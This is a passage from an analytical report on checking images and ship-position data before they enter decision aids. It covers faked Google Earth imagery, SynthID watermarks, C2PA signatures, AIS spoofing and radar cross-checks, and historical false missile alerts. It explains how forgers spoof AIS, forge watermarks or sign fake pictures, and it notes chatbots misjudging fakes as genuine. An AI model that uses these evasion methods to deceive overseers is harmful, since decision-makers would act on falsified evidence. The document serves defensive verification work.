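Google correctly replied that the fakes stayed out of the main map, so the archive remained intact. But screenshots of Google Earth became weaker evidence. Fact-checkers commonly finish by publishing one next to the disputed picture, and readers accept it because it looks like Google Earth. Fact-checkers can easily address this by also publishing the coordinates and image date, so that readers can open the map themselves. For the same reason, a decision aid should fetch its reference images directly from the supplier and never accept a picture of a map in their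 place.

A fake built on Google Earth is also vulnerable because its original is public. An investigator who searches the dated images of the place may find the one the forger started from, as investigators did using the parked cars at Manama. The original is easier to recognize because the tool was designed to keep the surroundings looking the same.

Altering the archive would be much worse, because the comparison would then give the wrong answer. If an official map shows a farm where there is a missile site, a true picture of the site won't match the map and will look like the forgery. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Israel replaced several military facilities on its official map with fake farms and deserts, while the Russian service Yandex blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. Blurring at least shows viewers where to look. The federation fears that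 a government will instead ask a mapping company under its influence to edit images of a new silo so that nothing looks odd.

The federation doubts that such edits would fool another country's military intelligence, which has other sources. A decision aid that uses public maps as its background might have no other source. Google Earth's "detect change" tool, introduced in May 2026, compares two years of data and marks where the ground has changed. Such software would report a change edited into an image as real, or miss a real change that somebody had edited out.

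Copying can then preserve an error for decades. *Adding an AI tool to Google Earth shook our trust in maps* (Cheshire, 2026) gives the example of the Kong Mountains, a West African range that never existed. The range appeared on a British map in 1798, and mapmakers copied it from one another for most of the next century, until a French officer travelled through the region in the late 1880s and found no mountains. A reader in 1850 could have found the range in a dozen atlases that all relied on the same source.

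An organisation can protect itself by keeping dated copies of its reference images, or at least their hashes, the short strings computed from each file. If the supplier's 2024 image has a different hash in 2026, the file has changed. Someone should check why, though the reason may be innocent, since suppliers reprocess old images to improve colour and alignment.

### What a watermark can show

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the two neural networks that SynthID uses, an encoder and a decoder. After a generator finishes a picture, the encoder adds a mark by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The decoder estimates whether a picture contains the mark, without needing the original picture or the request that produced it. The mark can also carry a short coded message.

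The mark is in the pixels, so it's meant to survive compression and resizing. Information stored alongside the picture is much easier to lose. Google said in May 2026 that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos (Tech Newsday, *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, 2026).

When Gowal and colleagues compared their watermark with rivals, they set each system's detection threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would raise a false alarm. Suppose a decoder with that false-alarm rate checks 10,000 pictures, and the other figures are invented: 100 of the pictures are fake, one fake in five comes from a generator that adds the mark, and the decoder still finds the mark in 95% of those. It would flag 19 fakes and about 10 genuine pictures, and miss the other 81 fakes. About two-thirds of its flags would be right, compared with 9% for the best of the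 Oak Ridge detectors at the same base rate. If the decoder finds no mark in a picture, a 50% suspicion of forgery should fall only to about 45%.

So a mark is good evidence that a cooperating company's software made or edited the picture. A missing mark proves nothing, because a forger may have used a generator that doesn't add one, or may have removed the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, and aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

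Their list of attacks also includes forging the mark by putting it on a picture that the generator didn't make. A government could mark a copy of a genuine photograph of an atrocity, then announce that it had detected AI. A real picture may also carry the mark for an innocent reason, such as the photographer having used a Google tool to tidy it up. In either case, the useful next step is to look for an earlier copy without the mark.

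The checks people ran on the Google Earth fakes failed to identify them as fake. Van Ess ran some through one of Google's verification tools, which found no SynthID watermark, according to Deepfake Watch. BBC Verify got Gemini, Google's chatbot, to call its own fakes real. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the mark was missing, damaged or misread.

The chatbot's answers may be unreliable. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes Gemini giving inconsistent answers about whether Google's AI had altered a White House picture of an arrested activist. AFP's *AI's blind spot* reports that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both called a protest picture genuine, although Gemini had made it. A chatbot can give a fluent opinion on a picture whether or not it has consulted the decoder. An overseer should therefore get the decoder's result directly, with a separate answer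 for "could not tell".

The Federation of American Scientists objects that Google's defence leaves viewers to check pictures themselves, and that casual viewers won't bother. This is a serious objection to relying on SynthID for social media, but a weaker one for a decision aid, which can check every picture it receives.

In its instructions, Google also promised a visible watermark and offered no way to export the pictures. Hong (2026) reports in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* that the marks were only digital. Even if there was a visible mark, users could take a screenshot and crop the mark out.

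### How a signed provenance record works

A watermark mostly helps to identify fakes, while a signed provenance record can also provide evidence that a picture is genuine. The usual standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies founded in 2021. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a damaged bridge with a camera that follows the standard.

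The camera computes a hash of the image and puts the hash into a record with other statements, such as the time and the camera model. It then signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

RSA, one of the signature methods that the standard allows, is simple enough to do by hand if the numbers are tiny and we leave out some safeguards. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. If the hash is 4, the camera raises it to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

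*signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16*

The checker raises the signature to the power of 3:

*16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4*

The result equals the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the picture and its hash becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. To sign the altered picture, the forger needs the 7. The 7 is easy to work out here because 33 is just 3 × 11. A typical real key uses a number of more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor such a number in a practical time.

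So far, the check shows only that the holder of some key signed this file. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a given public key belongs to a particular company or device. Checking software keeps a list of trusted authorities, as a web browser does.

When a picture editor crops the photograph, the hash no longer matches. Editing software that follows the standard therefore writes a new record with a new hash, notes the crop, attaches the camera's record and signs everything with its own key. A newspaper can add another record in the same way. If the picture passes through a program that ignores the standard, the history ends there.

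A checker works backwards from the latest record. It recomputes the hash, tests the signature, confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and looks up whether anyone has revoked it. For the earlier records, it can test the camera's signature, but it can't recompute the camera's hash without the uncropped picture. It has to rely on the editor's statement that cropping was the only change.

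If the hash doesn't match, the file has changed since the last signature. Someone may have added a crater, or a website may have shrunk the picture to save space. A valid record may identify the picture as AI-generated, because generators can sign their output too. An overseer who sees only a green tick marked "signed" could easily take it to mean that the picture is a real photograph.

### Valid signatures on false pictures

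A digital signature shows that a file was signed with a particular key, but it doesn't prove what was in front of the camera or when. A photographer can use an untampered camera to photograph a printed fake or a fake shown on a good screen. The camera's clock can be wrong. A signature also can't reveal that a tank in the picture is an inflatable decoy. The key's owner can also lie, which matters if the owner is a party to the war.

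The device may also be at fault. In 2025 Nikon began offering C2PA signing on one of its cameras. Within weeks a user showed, without breaking the cryptography, that the camera could put a valid signature on a picture it had not authentically taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

The system worked to the extent that checkers could learn of the revocation and stop trusting the certificates. But revocation can't separate genuine pictures from fake ones, so photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost the benefit of their signatures. If a key is stolen on a known date, trusted timestamps can show which signatures were made before the theft, and checkers can still trust those. Timestamps don't help when the camera was faulty from the start, because none of its signatures predate the fault.

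A decision aid has to do more than check a picture's signature on arrival, because the maker may revoke the certificate after the aid has used the picture in a recommendation. The system has to keep the certificate details with the picture so that it can find every recommendation that used the picture.

### Sealed cameras and unsigned satellites

The strictest routine use of signed pictures is probably in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, keeps cameras in nuclear plants around the world. Guarding against faked pictures is harder for the agency than for a newspaper, because the people with the strongest motive to fake them have the camera in their building all year.

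The agency's modern cameras sign each image inside a protected housing before sending it. If sensors detect an attempt to open the housing, the camera erases its keys. Inspectors also attach seals and examine them on later visits. They know where each camera is and what it should show. They space the pictures closely enough that the operator can't move a container of fuel unnoticed between two of them, and a gap in the sequence is a reason to investigate.

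The cryptographic signature shows that the picture came from the camera. The other safeguards, which are the seals, the fixed view and the visits, give reason to think that the camera was recording the real scene. All of them depend on the host's cooperation. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The signatures on the old pictures were still valid, but those pictures couldn't show what happened in the workshops afterwards.

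A satellite is in some ways easier to protect than a camera in someone else's plant, because hardly anyone can physically tamper with it. If the satellite signed its readings on board, a ground station could reject false signals like the ones that could add fires to NASA's map. But before a customer sees a satellite image, the supplier corrects its brightness and fits it to the terrain, which changes nearly every pixel, and a radar image doesn't exist until a computer has combined the echoes. The satellite's signature can therefore cover only the raw data, and the supplier has to sign a record of each later step.

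In 2026, the practice of marking where images come from is uneven. The EU's Copernicus programme runs a traceability service that publishes signed records with the hashes of its satellite products, so a user can check that a downloaded file is the one the programme released. The check can detect changes made as the file passes through archives and resellers, but it doesn't prove that the satellite's readings were right.

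Commercial operators don't appear to sign their images as standard practice. Established operators supply a capture time and a handling record, but generally as ordinary data that anyone with the file can edit. A customer who downloads an image from the operator's server over a secure connection has good reason to trust its origin, but someone who receives the file from a colleague by email has much less. The Federation of American Scientists observes that when one platform blurs a site, an unblurred image is fairly easy to find on another, particularly one in a different legal jurisdiction. Comparing images from different suppliers is still a better check on most commercial pictures than the handling record.

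### What to require of images entering a decision aid

A missing record is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures carry records. Suppose that 5% of genuine pictures on social media carry a valid record and that no fakes do. A missing record is then only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, times as probable for a fake as for a genuine picture, so it should raise a 50% suspicion that a picture is fake to about 51%.

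If a supplier signs everything, 99.9% of its genuine files might arrive with a valid signature. If the forger can't sign, a missing signature is then 1,000 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine file, which raises a 1% suspicion to 91%. Signing every file therefore makes imitation very hard. Signing only half gives the overseer little protection, because a forger can imitate the unsigned half.

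An overseer should therefore contractually require regular suppliers to sign their images, as close to the sensor as the equipment allows. The organisation should choose which signers it trusts and for what, because a valid certificate for a tourist's camera is not a reason to trust a picture of a missile base. Every file should arrive in its original form, and the system should store it with its hash and the result of each check. Until commercial suppliers sign their images, downloading them directly from the operator is a reasonable substitute, provided the system computes the hash immediately.

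| What arrives | What it supports | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from a contracted supplier | The file is the one the supplier signed | Use it, and corroborate it if the decision is grave |
| Valid signature from an unfamiliar source | The holder of that key signed it | Find out who the holder is and what they want |
| Signature that no longer matches | The file has changed since signing | Ask for the original |
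| No signature from a supplier that always signs | Something has gone wrong, possibly forgery | Hold the file and contact the supplier by another route |
| AI watermark | A cooperating generator made or edited at least part of it | Set it aside unless someone finds an unmarked original |
| No record, from the public | Almost nothing either way | Treat it as an unconfirmed report |

A label on the screen may not be enough to enforce these rules. Hong quotes Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, who has found in ongoing research that ordinary disclaimers often don't stop people from following a chatbot's harmful advice. Black's work concerns text, and trained analysts looking at pictures may be more likely to heed a warning. Still, having the software leave a watermarked picture out of its analysis until a person puts it back would be safer than including the picture with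 a small warning.

For years, most pictures will be unsigned ones from the public, and some of these will be the most valuable evidence available. People photographing a bombed street use whatever phone they have, and the services they post through often remove the records of where a picture came from. Refusing all unsigned pictures would exclude what these witnesses recorded, while still admitting pictures from any government with a certificate. It would be better to admit the unsigned pictures, run the decision aid again without them, and, if the recommendation changes, check their origins before anyone acts.

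## False ship positions and the use of radar to check them

Ships' position reports also usually arrive without a signature, and they are easier to fake than photographs. On 22 November 2026, a very large Iranian oil tanker named *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", appeared on ship-tracking sites in the Persian Gulf. By the next day, its reported positions showed it past the American ships blockading Iran. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), analysts think the position was fake and the ship may not exist. It had no earlier voyages on record and no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for life. A decision aid that used these reports to monitor the blockade could have recommended intercepting the tanker.

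### How a ship reports its position

AIS was designed to prevent collisions, and international rules require it on most large ships. A transponder takes the ship's position from a satellite-navigation receiver, usually GPS. It adds an identification number, speed and course, and broadcasts the result every few seconds or minutes. Nearby ships, coastal stations and satellites pick it up. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a standard position report, which is 168 bits long and has no room for a cryptographic signature.

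A crew can make its ship's transponder broadcast false coordinates. Someone ashore can also transmit counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, known as spoofing, so that an honest crew's equipment calculates and broadcasts the wrong position. A forger can also send invented messages to a tracking site over the internet, without using radio. Sites such as AISHub collect reports from contributors, and other companies reuse the data, so one contributor's invented reports can end up in commercial products.

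### The false warships of 2020 and 2021

Bjorn Bergman, an analyst for the monitoring groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, first found invented tracks in a harmless setting. Sailing boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although the shore antennas that had supposedly received their signals had a range of about 60 miles. The boats came from a website that ran simulated races, and somebody had fed their positions into a public AIS site.

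On 4 and 5 February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels seemed to be on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks looked real on a map. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, Bergman recounts that he checked the rest of the data in the messages and found a pattern that genuine broadcasts lacked. The article doesn't specify the pattern, presumably so that forgers can't correct it.

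A search for the same pattern turned up suspicious positions for nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021. Only coastal stations, not satellites, had reported these positions. A station at Gdynia in Poland had supposedly received a signal from one ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away.

Bergman then compared the tracks with European satellite images taken at the same times. AIS placed the USNS *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American survey ship, in the North Sea on 18 September 2020. The radar image showed two Norwegian trawlers of 35 and 27 metres nearby, but not the *Heezen*. Five days later the track entered the Baltic, and four days after that the ship was off Virginia, roughly 4,000 nautical miles away. To make that trip in four days, it would have needed to average more than 40 knots.

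An optical image likewise showed empty sea where AIS had placed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships. Bergman checked 15 naval vessels against images and found none of them at the suspicious positions. He also checked the same vessels at times when their broadcasts looked normal, and every time there was a ship in the right place. Without this control, the empty images might only have meant that the satellites were bad at detecting warships. Still, 15 is a small sample. Even if Bergman had picked the vessels at random, up to about 18% of the suspicious tracks could be genuine, since he would still have had about a 5% chance (0.82¹⁵) of picking none of the genuine ones.

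Several of the tracks put NATO warships inside Russian waters. In June 2021 AIS showed the British destroyer *Defender* leaving Odessa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it still at the quay. A few days later *Defender* sailed through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. A false track placing the ship closer to shore that day would have been much harder to refute. Bergman could not establish who made the tracks.

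### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Invented ships are rare compared with real ships reporting wrong positions because of interference. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched AIS data from over 367,000 vessels, covering about ten weeks ending in early February 2025. They found 31 areas where many ships reported impossible movements at once, and judged the evidence of spoofing strong in 22 of them. In the Black Sea they counted between 902 and 2,297 affected ships, depending on how strict the test was.

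One of the areas was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. Four months earlier, the reported positions of nearby ships had jumped onto false tracks at the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre.

Interference with ship positions in the Gulf became much worse when the Iran war began on 28 February 2026. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, counted more than 1,100 affected ships in 24 hours, some of which falsely appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. India Shipping News' *GPS Jamming rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* put the number at over 1,650 by 7 March. But *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026), from the surveyors' professional body RICS, gives only 655 ships and 1,735 incidents as of 24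 March, and a later Windward page uses the 1,100 figure for the war's first two weeks. In November, Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, put the number at up to 1,000 ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz. These counts are good evidence that the problem was large, but they don't establish its exact size.

In the Baltic, Winkel and colleagues found ships sailing normally past the Danish island of Bornholm and then abruptly appearing near Kaliningrad. *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet* (Kusier, 2026) reports that monitoring stations on the Polish coast detected interference during 11.39% of June 2026, or more than two and a half hours a day.

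Some ships are also missing from AIS data. In September 2026 the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval information service for merchant shipping, compared two counts of traffic through Hormuz. Independent tracking data showed fewer than ten ships in each direction, while US naval data showed about 30 a day in total (JMIC, 2026). A decision aid that relied on AIS would have missed much of the traffic.

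### Is the movement physically possible?

The simplest check uses only the ship's position reports. If a ship sends two positions 10 km apart within two minutes, it would have to be travelling at least 300 km/h, or about 162 knots. Raymaker and colleagues flag any speed over 60 knots, since large merchant ships stay below 30. They also flag positions that are on land or more than 5 km from where the ship's earlier course and speed would have taken it. To screen out brief glitches, they require at least 70% of the reports in half an hour to fail.

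Turns can also reveal a false position, because a loaded supertanker can't turn 90 degrees in ten seconds. Draught, the depth of the hull below the water, provides another check. A tanker that reports a draught of 20 metres can't be in a channel 12 metres deep, and one whose draught falls sharply should have stopped somewhere to unload. But crews enter the draught by hand and often forget to update it.

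An unusually regular track can also be a sign of false positions. Bergman noticed that the reported course and speed of a Russian-flagged tanker, the *Kapitan Schemilkin*, lacked the normal small variations, according to SeafoodSource's *Global Fishing Watch, SkyTruth warn of vessels falsifying coordinates*. Around Kaliningrad, Winkel and colleagues found smooth circles with several ships on each. The circles off Haifa were irregular and usually had one ship each, so they were probably real manoeuvres.

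Data from nearby ships help to show whether a crew is lying about its position or being deceived about it. The typical area that Raymaker and colleagues identified contained affected ships from 30 flag states, so it is very unlikely that the crews were colluding. The sanctioned tanker *Hyperion*, by contrast, reported false positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route had no trouble. Its operators had a reason to leave AIS on, because insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign.

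The two teams treat one kind of jump differently. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump due north, south, east or west at once. Raymaker and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of spoofing, and they found the same event in a public American feed. But Winkel and colleagues discard jumps along a single axis, because an error in one coordinate would produce them. The jumps also extended across thousands of kilometres, while a transmitter on the ground reaches only a few dozen. A data fault is still a serious possibility, so the figure of 22 may be slightly too high.

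A careful forger can pass all of these tests, as the false warships did at first sight. Small errors can also pass. When Qatar halted all shipping over a "GPS fault" in October 2025, ships reported position drifts of two to five nautical miles, according to RICS. If a drift of that size happens slowly enough, it never produces an impossible jump.

### Where did the signal come from?

The next check is whether the right stations received the message. AIS signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range:

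*range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√height of receiver + √height of ship's antenna)*

With heights in metres, a receiver at 100 m and a ship's antenna at 25 m give a range of 4.12 × (√100 + √25), or about 62 km. Unusual weather can greatly extend this range, and Winkel and colleagues give about 200 km as typical for their network. A range of 300 miles is still very suspicious, as is a ship that only one contributor ever receives in waters with a dozen stations.

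Signal timing gives a more exact answer. Radio waves cover 300 metres in a microsecond. If a ship reports a position 20 km from station A and 50 km from station B, its signal should reach B 100 microseconds after it reaches A. If the gap is 40 microseconds, the ship is only 12 km closer to A than to B, so the reported position is false. Two stations narrow the true position to a curve, and further stations can fix the point. The time field in an AIS position report records only whole seconds, so the stations need very accurate clocks of their own, which they often set by GPS.

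Satellites can use frequency instead. A satellite moving at 7.5 km/s receives a signal from straight ahead at a slightly higher frequency, and one from behind at a lower frequency:

*largest shift = 162 MHz × 7.5 / 300,000 ≈ 4,050 Hz*

If a ship reports a position well ahead of the satellite but its signal arrives thousands of hertz too low for that position, the transmitter is somewhere else. Small differences are weak evidence, since no ship's transmitter is exactly on frequency.

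A signal's timing and frequency show where the transmitter is, whatever coordinates the message contains, so they can be used to detect false positions from both lying crews and GPS spoofing. But an overseer who buys finished AIS data gets only the messages, so they can't do either test. Some companies separately sell the locations of ships' radio emissions. In *Pairing AIS with RF*, Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) put the accuracy of one such service at about 1 km in good conditions, with a new observation roughly every three hours.

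### Matching AIS tracks to radar images

A radar satellite can detect a ship that isn't transmitting, so its images can be used to check reported positions. On 5 July 2025, interference made the reported position of the tanker *Skipper* move in a circle at an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. A few hours later, its operators probably began sending a false track of their own, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). Early the next morning, the radar satellite Sentinel-1 imaged the reported position and showed no ship there. Bergman considers Sentinel-1 reliable for anything over 50 metres long, and the *Skipper* is 333 metres long.

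To do this automatically, software finds bright spots on the sea, estimates where each AIS ship was at the moment of the image, and pairs them up. If the last AIS report is ten minutes old, a ship at 15 knots has moved 4.6 km. Radar also puts moving ships in slightly the wrong place along the satellite's path:

*displacement = distance to satellite × ship's speed towards it / satellite's speed*

For a ship 850 km away that is approaching at 5 m/s, the shift is 850 × 5 / 7,500, or about 0.57 km. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) lists ship motion and wakes among the causes of such shifts. It advises researchers not to call an unmatched spot a "dark" ship, meaning one that hides its position, unless they document their matching method.

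A search area wide enough to allow for these errors may contain the wrong ship. If ships are scattered at random, the chance that at least one lies within the search radius of an invented position is:

*chance of a false match = 1 − e^(−density × π × radius²)*

With five ships per 100 square kilometres, the chance that a real ship lies within 2 km of an invented position is about 47%. In open ocean, with one ship per 1,000 square kilometres, it is about 1%. A forger therefore has an advantage in crowded water, where a real ship's radar spot may seem to confirm the invented one. Matching each radar spot to only one ship counters this, because a spot already explained by a real ship can't also support the invented one.

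Grimm and colleagues measured the accuracy of automatic matching on a closely related problem, using simulated satellite detections of ships' radio emissions. Like radar spots, these detections don't identify the ship. When several cargo ships were possible matches, the best method, which picked the track closest in space and time, chose the right ship 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a more elaborate statistical model. The simpler method was also fairly good at identifying detections that belonged to no AIS track, with an AUC of 0.904.

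These figures are only a rough guide to radar. Grimm and colleagues removed tracks with gaps or odd speeds, which are what a forger would produce. They also placed each detection near an actual AIS report, so the ship's movement between reports couldn't cause errors. This probably made the simplest method look better than it is. Real radar images usually locate a ship to better than 1 km, which should help. Even so, with one match in ten wrong, a person should look at the image before anyone acts on a match.

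### What radar can't settle

Radar can show that a ship of about the right length is at a position, but not which ship it is. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates a ship's class and tonnage from a radar image, then looks for an AIS match to identify the ship. That match may appear to confirm a false AIS identity. For example, a sanctioned tanker that uses the identity of another tanker of the same size will pass this check.

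The gaps between images are the other large weakness. When Bergman did his study, Sentinel-1 covered any given place in Europe about every other day. A ship at 15 knots can travel more than 1,300 km in two days. One suspicious track showed the American destroyer *Roosevelt* briefly inside Russian waters, and there was no image to check it against. The satellite's timetable is public, so a crew can choose to send false positions only between passes.

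A radar spot without an AIS track is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many ships are missing from public tracking data and warships have no duty to broadcast. A *Nature* study described in SiliconANGLE's *AI reveals that up to 75% of large fishing vessels avoid being* (2024) estimates that the data omit as many as three in four big fishing boats and roughly one in four transport and energy ships. An empty patch of sea where a 333-metre tanker should be is much stronger evidence, if the sea was calm enough for radar and the time of the image is right.

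### How many false sources are too many

Because every check has gaps, an overseer will want to compare several sources, but the comparison stops working if a forger controls too many of them. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the limit for control systems in which an attacker can make a captured sensor report anything. When all n sensors measure the same quantity and up to s of them may be false, an overseer can be certain of recovering the true value only if n is greater than 2s.

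Suppose five sources report a tanker's position, and at most two of them can be false. Three place it off Fujairah and two place it off Kharg Island. If the tanker were off Kharg Island, all three Fujairah reports would be false, which is more than two, so it must be off Fujairah.

Now suppose that up to three of the five reports may be false, and the forger uses all three. Two sources put the tanker off Fujairah, where it is, and three put it off Kharg, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer. No method of analysing the reports can correct this, because the same five reports would appear if the tanker were off Fujairah and three were false, or if it were off Kharg and two were false, and both cases are within the limit.

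The same thing happens whenever n is 2s or less, because the forger can split the reports into two groups that are each small enough to be the false one. Fawzi and colleagues allow the sensors to report repeatedly while the system changes, but the errors can still be corrected only if fewer than half of the sensors are false.

The general form of the condition counts only sensors whose readings would differ if the truth were different. Radar therefore does not count as evidence of which tanker is present, because the image would look the same if another tanker of the same size were there. Five sources may count as evidence of a ship's position while only two of them count as evidence of its name.

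An overseer who can't recover the truth can often still tell that something is wrong. If at most three of the five sources can be false and all five agree, at least two honest ones are among them, so the answer is right. If they disagree, at least one is false, which may be reason enough to hold off acting. Real sensors also have ordinary errors, and *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the theory to cover them. If a source is accurate only to 1 km, a forger can shift the position it reports by a few hundred metres without anyone noticing.

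It is fair to object that overseers rarely need certainty and that the rule treats all sources alike. If the three Kharg reports are AIS feeds and the two Fujairah reports are a radar image and a harbour camera, the Fujairah reports deserve more belief despite being in the minority. The rule is most useful as a warning against accepting a position just because most sources report it, and someone still has to estimate s.

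### Five feeds that count as one

The rule also assumes the forger must falsify each sensor separately. In October 2025, ships in the Gulf and the Red Sea reported interference that affected their electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS and distress radios together, according to JMIC (2025). The affected equipment took positions from GPS, Galileo and GLONASS, so using three satellite systems did not solve the problem.

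A decision aid might receive a ship's position from five sources: AIS through a coastal station, AIS through a satellite, the chart, the plotting aid and the distress radio. All five would agree even if one transmitter on the coast had falsified them by faking the ship's GPS signal. Other dependence on GPS can be harder to spot. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* explains that GPS also synchronises ships' clocks and regulates radar equipment. A ship's radar can measure the distance to a headland without GPS, but the latitude and longitude on the screen may depend on it.

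| What the overseer has | Separate sources | False sources the overseer can correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Five feeds that all use satellite navigation | 1 | 0 |
| Four of those feeds and a radar satellite | 2 | 0, but a disagreement would be visible |
| Satellite navigation, a radar satellite and a harbour camera | 3 | 1 |
| Five sources with nothing in common | 5 | 2 |

In the second row, a simple vote would favour the false position four to one. One physically different sensor would help more than ten more AIS feeds, and the same reasoning supports requiring different kinds of sensor before a serious decision. Radar satellites also generally use navigation satellites to work out their own orbits, but a transmitter that misleads ships off Iran is unlikely to shift positions in the radar satellites' images by kilometres.

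### What generative AI changes

Ordinary software is enough to fake AIS data without generative AI, and the racing website used it to simulate whole fleets in 2019 and 2020. It took more work to make other evidence match the track, such as a photograph of the ship, a radar picture, a port document and a local news report, all with the right date, weather and cargo. A language model can now keep those details consistent and an image generator can supply the pictures, so one person can probably do what used to take a small team.

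Making fakes has become much easier, but getting them into separate channels has eased far less. A webcam in Odessa exposed the false track of *Defender* by showing the ship still at the quay. A forger could now easily publish a picture of an empty quay, but would still have to break into the webcam to change what it showed. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) treats AIS as one of the simplest feeds to falsify, and assumes that radar is very hard to fake because the false contact has to match the ship's expected signature.

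Whether that assumption holds depends on where the decision aid gets the radar image. If it accepts one from a social media post, a forger needs only an image generator. If it downloads the data directly from the European Space Agency, the forger has to break into the agency's systems or put a real object the size of a tanker in the right place when the satellite passes.

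## False missile warnings and the rule of two kinds of sensor

A radar satellite can expose a false ship track because it detects the ship itself rather than relying on the crew's radio message. Missile-warning crews have made a similar comparison since the Cold War, but they have much less time to do it. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine can arrive much sooner.

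American crews compare data from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, with data from ground radars, which track the missile's body. This practice is called dual phenomenology. In its strict form, it treats a warning as confirmed only when both kinds of sensor report it.

### A test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, showed an all-out Soviet nuclear strike. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre, its backup site, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. At least ten fighters took off, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

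The missiles in the false warning came from a test scenario. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, gives the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because software for testing the computers had somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

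Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that the operators could not immediately tell that the attack was false. This is unsurprising, since a good test scenario has to look like an attack. Checking provenance would not have helped, because the data came from NORAD's own computer over NORAD's own lines, and a digital signature added there would have been valid.

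Some of the sensors sent their readings directly to the other command posts as well as to NORAD, and within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the readings did not match the warning. The satellites and radars were all working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Brown was right to mention that the sensors were working, because a broken radar would also show no missiles.

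Senior officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes, by Brown's account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Wright also describes bomber crews being sent to their planes, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. Brown had better access to the facts but also a reason to reassure the president.

### Twos in place of zeros

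At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then soon after, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's second memorandum to Carter, explains that NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data arrived by a different route.

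Senate investigators Hart and Goldwater (1980) write in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that crews rejected the warning because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

To check the communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The cause was a faulty chip that replaced some of the zeros with twos.

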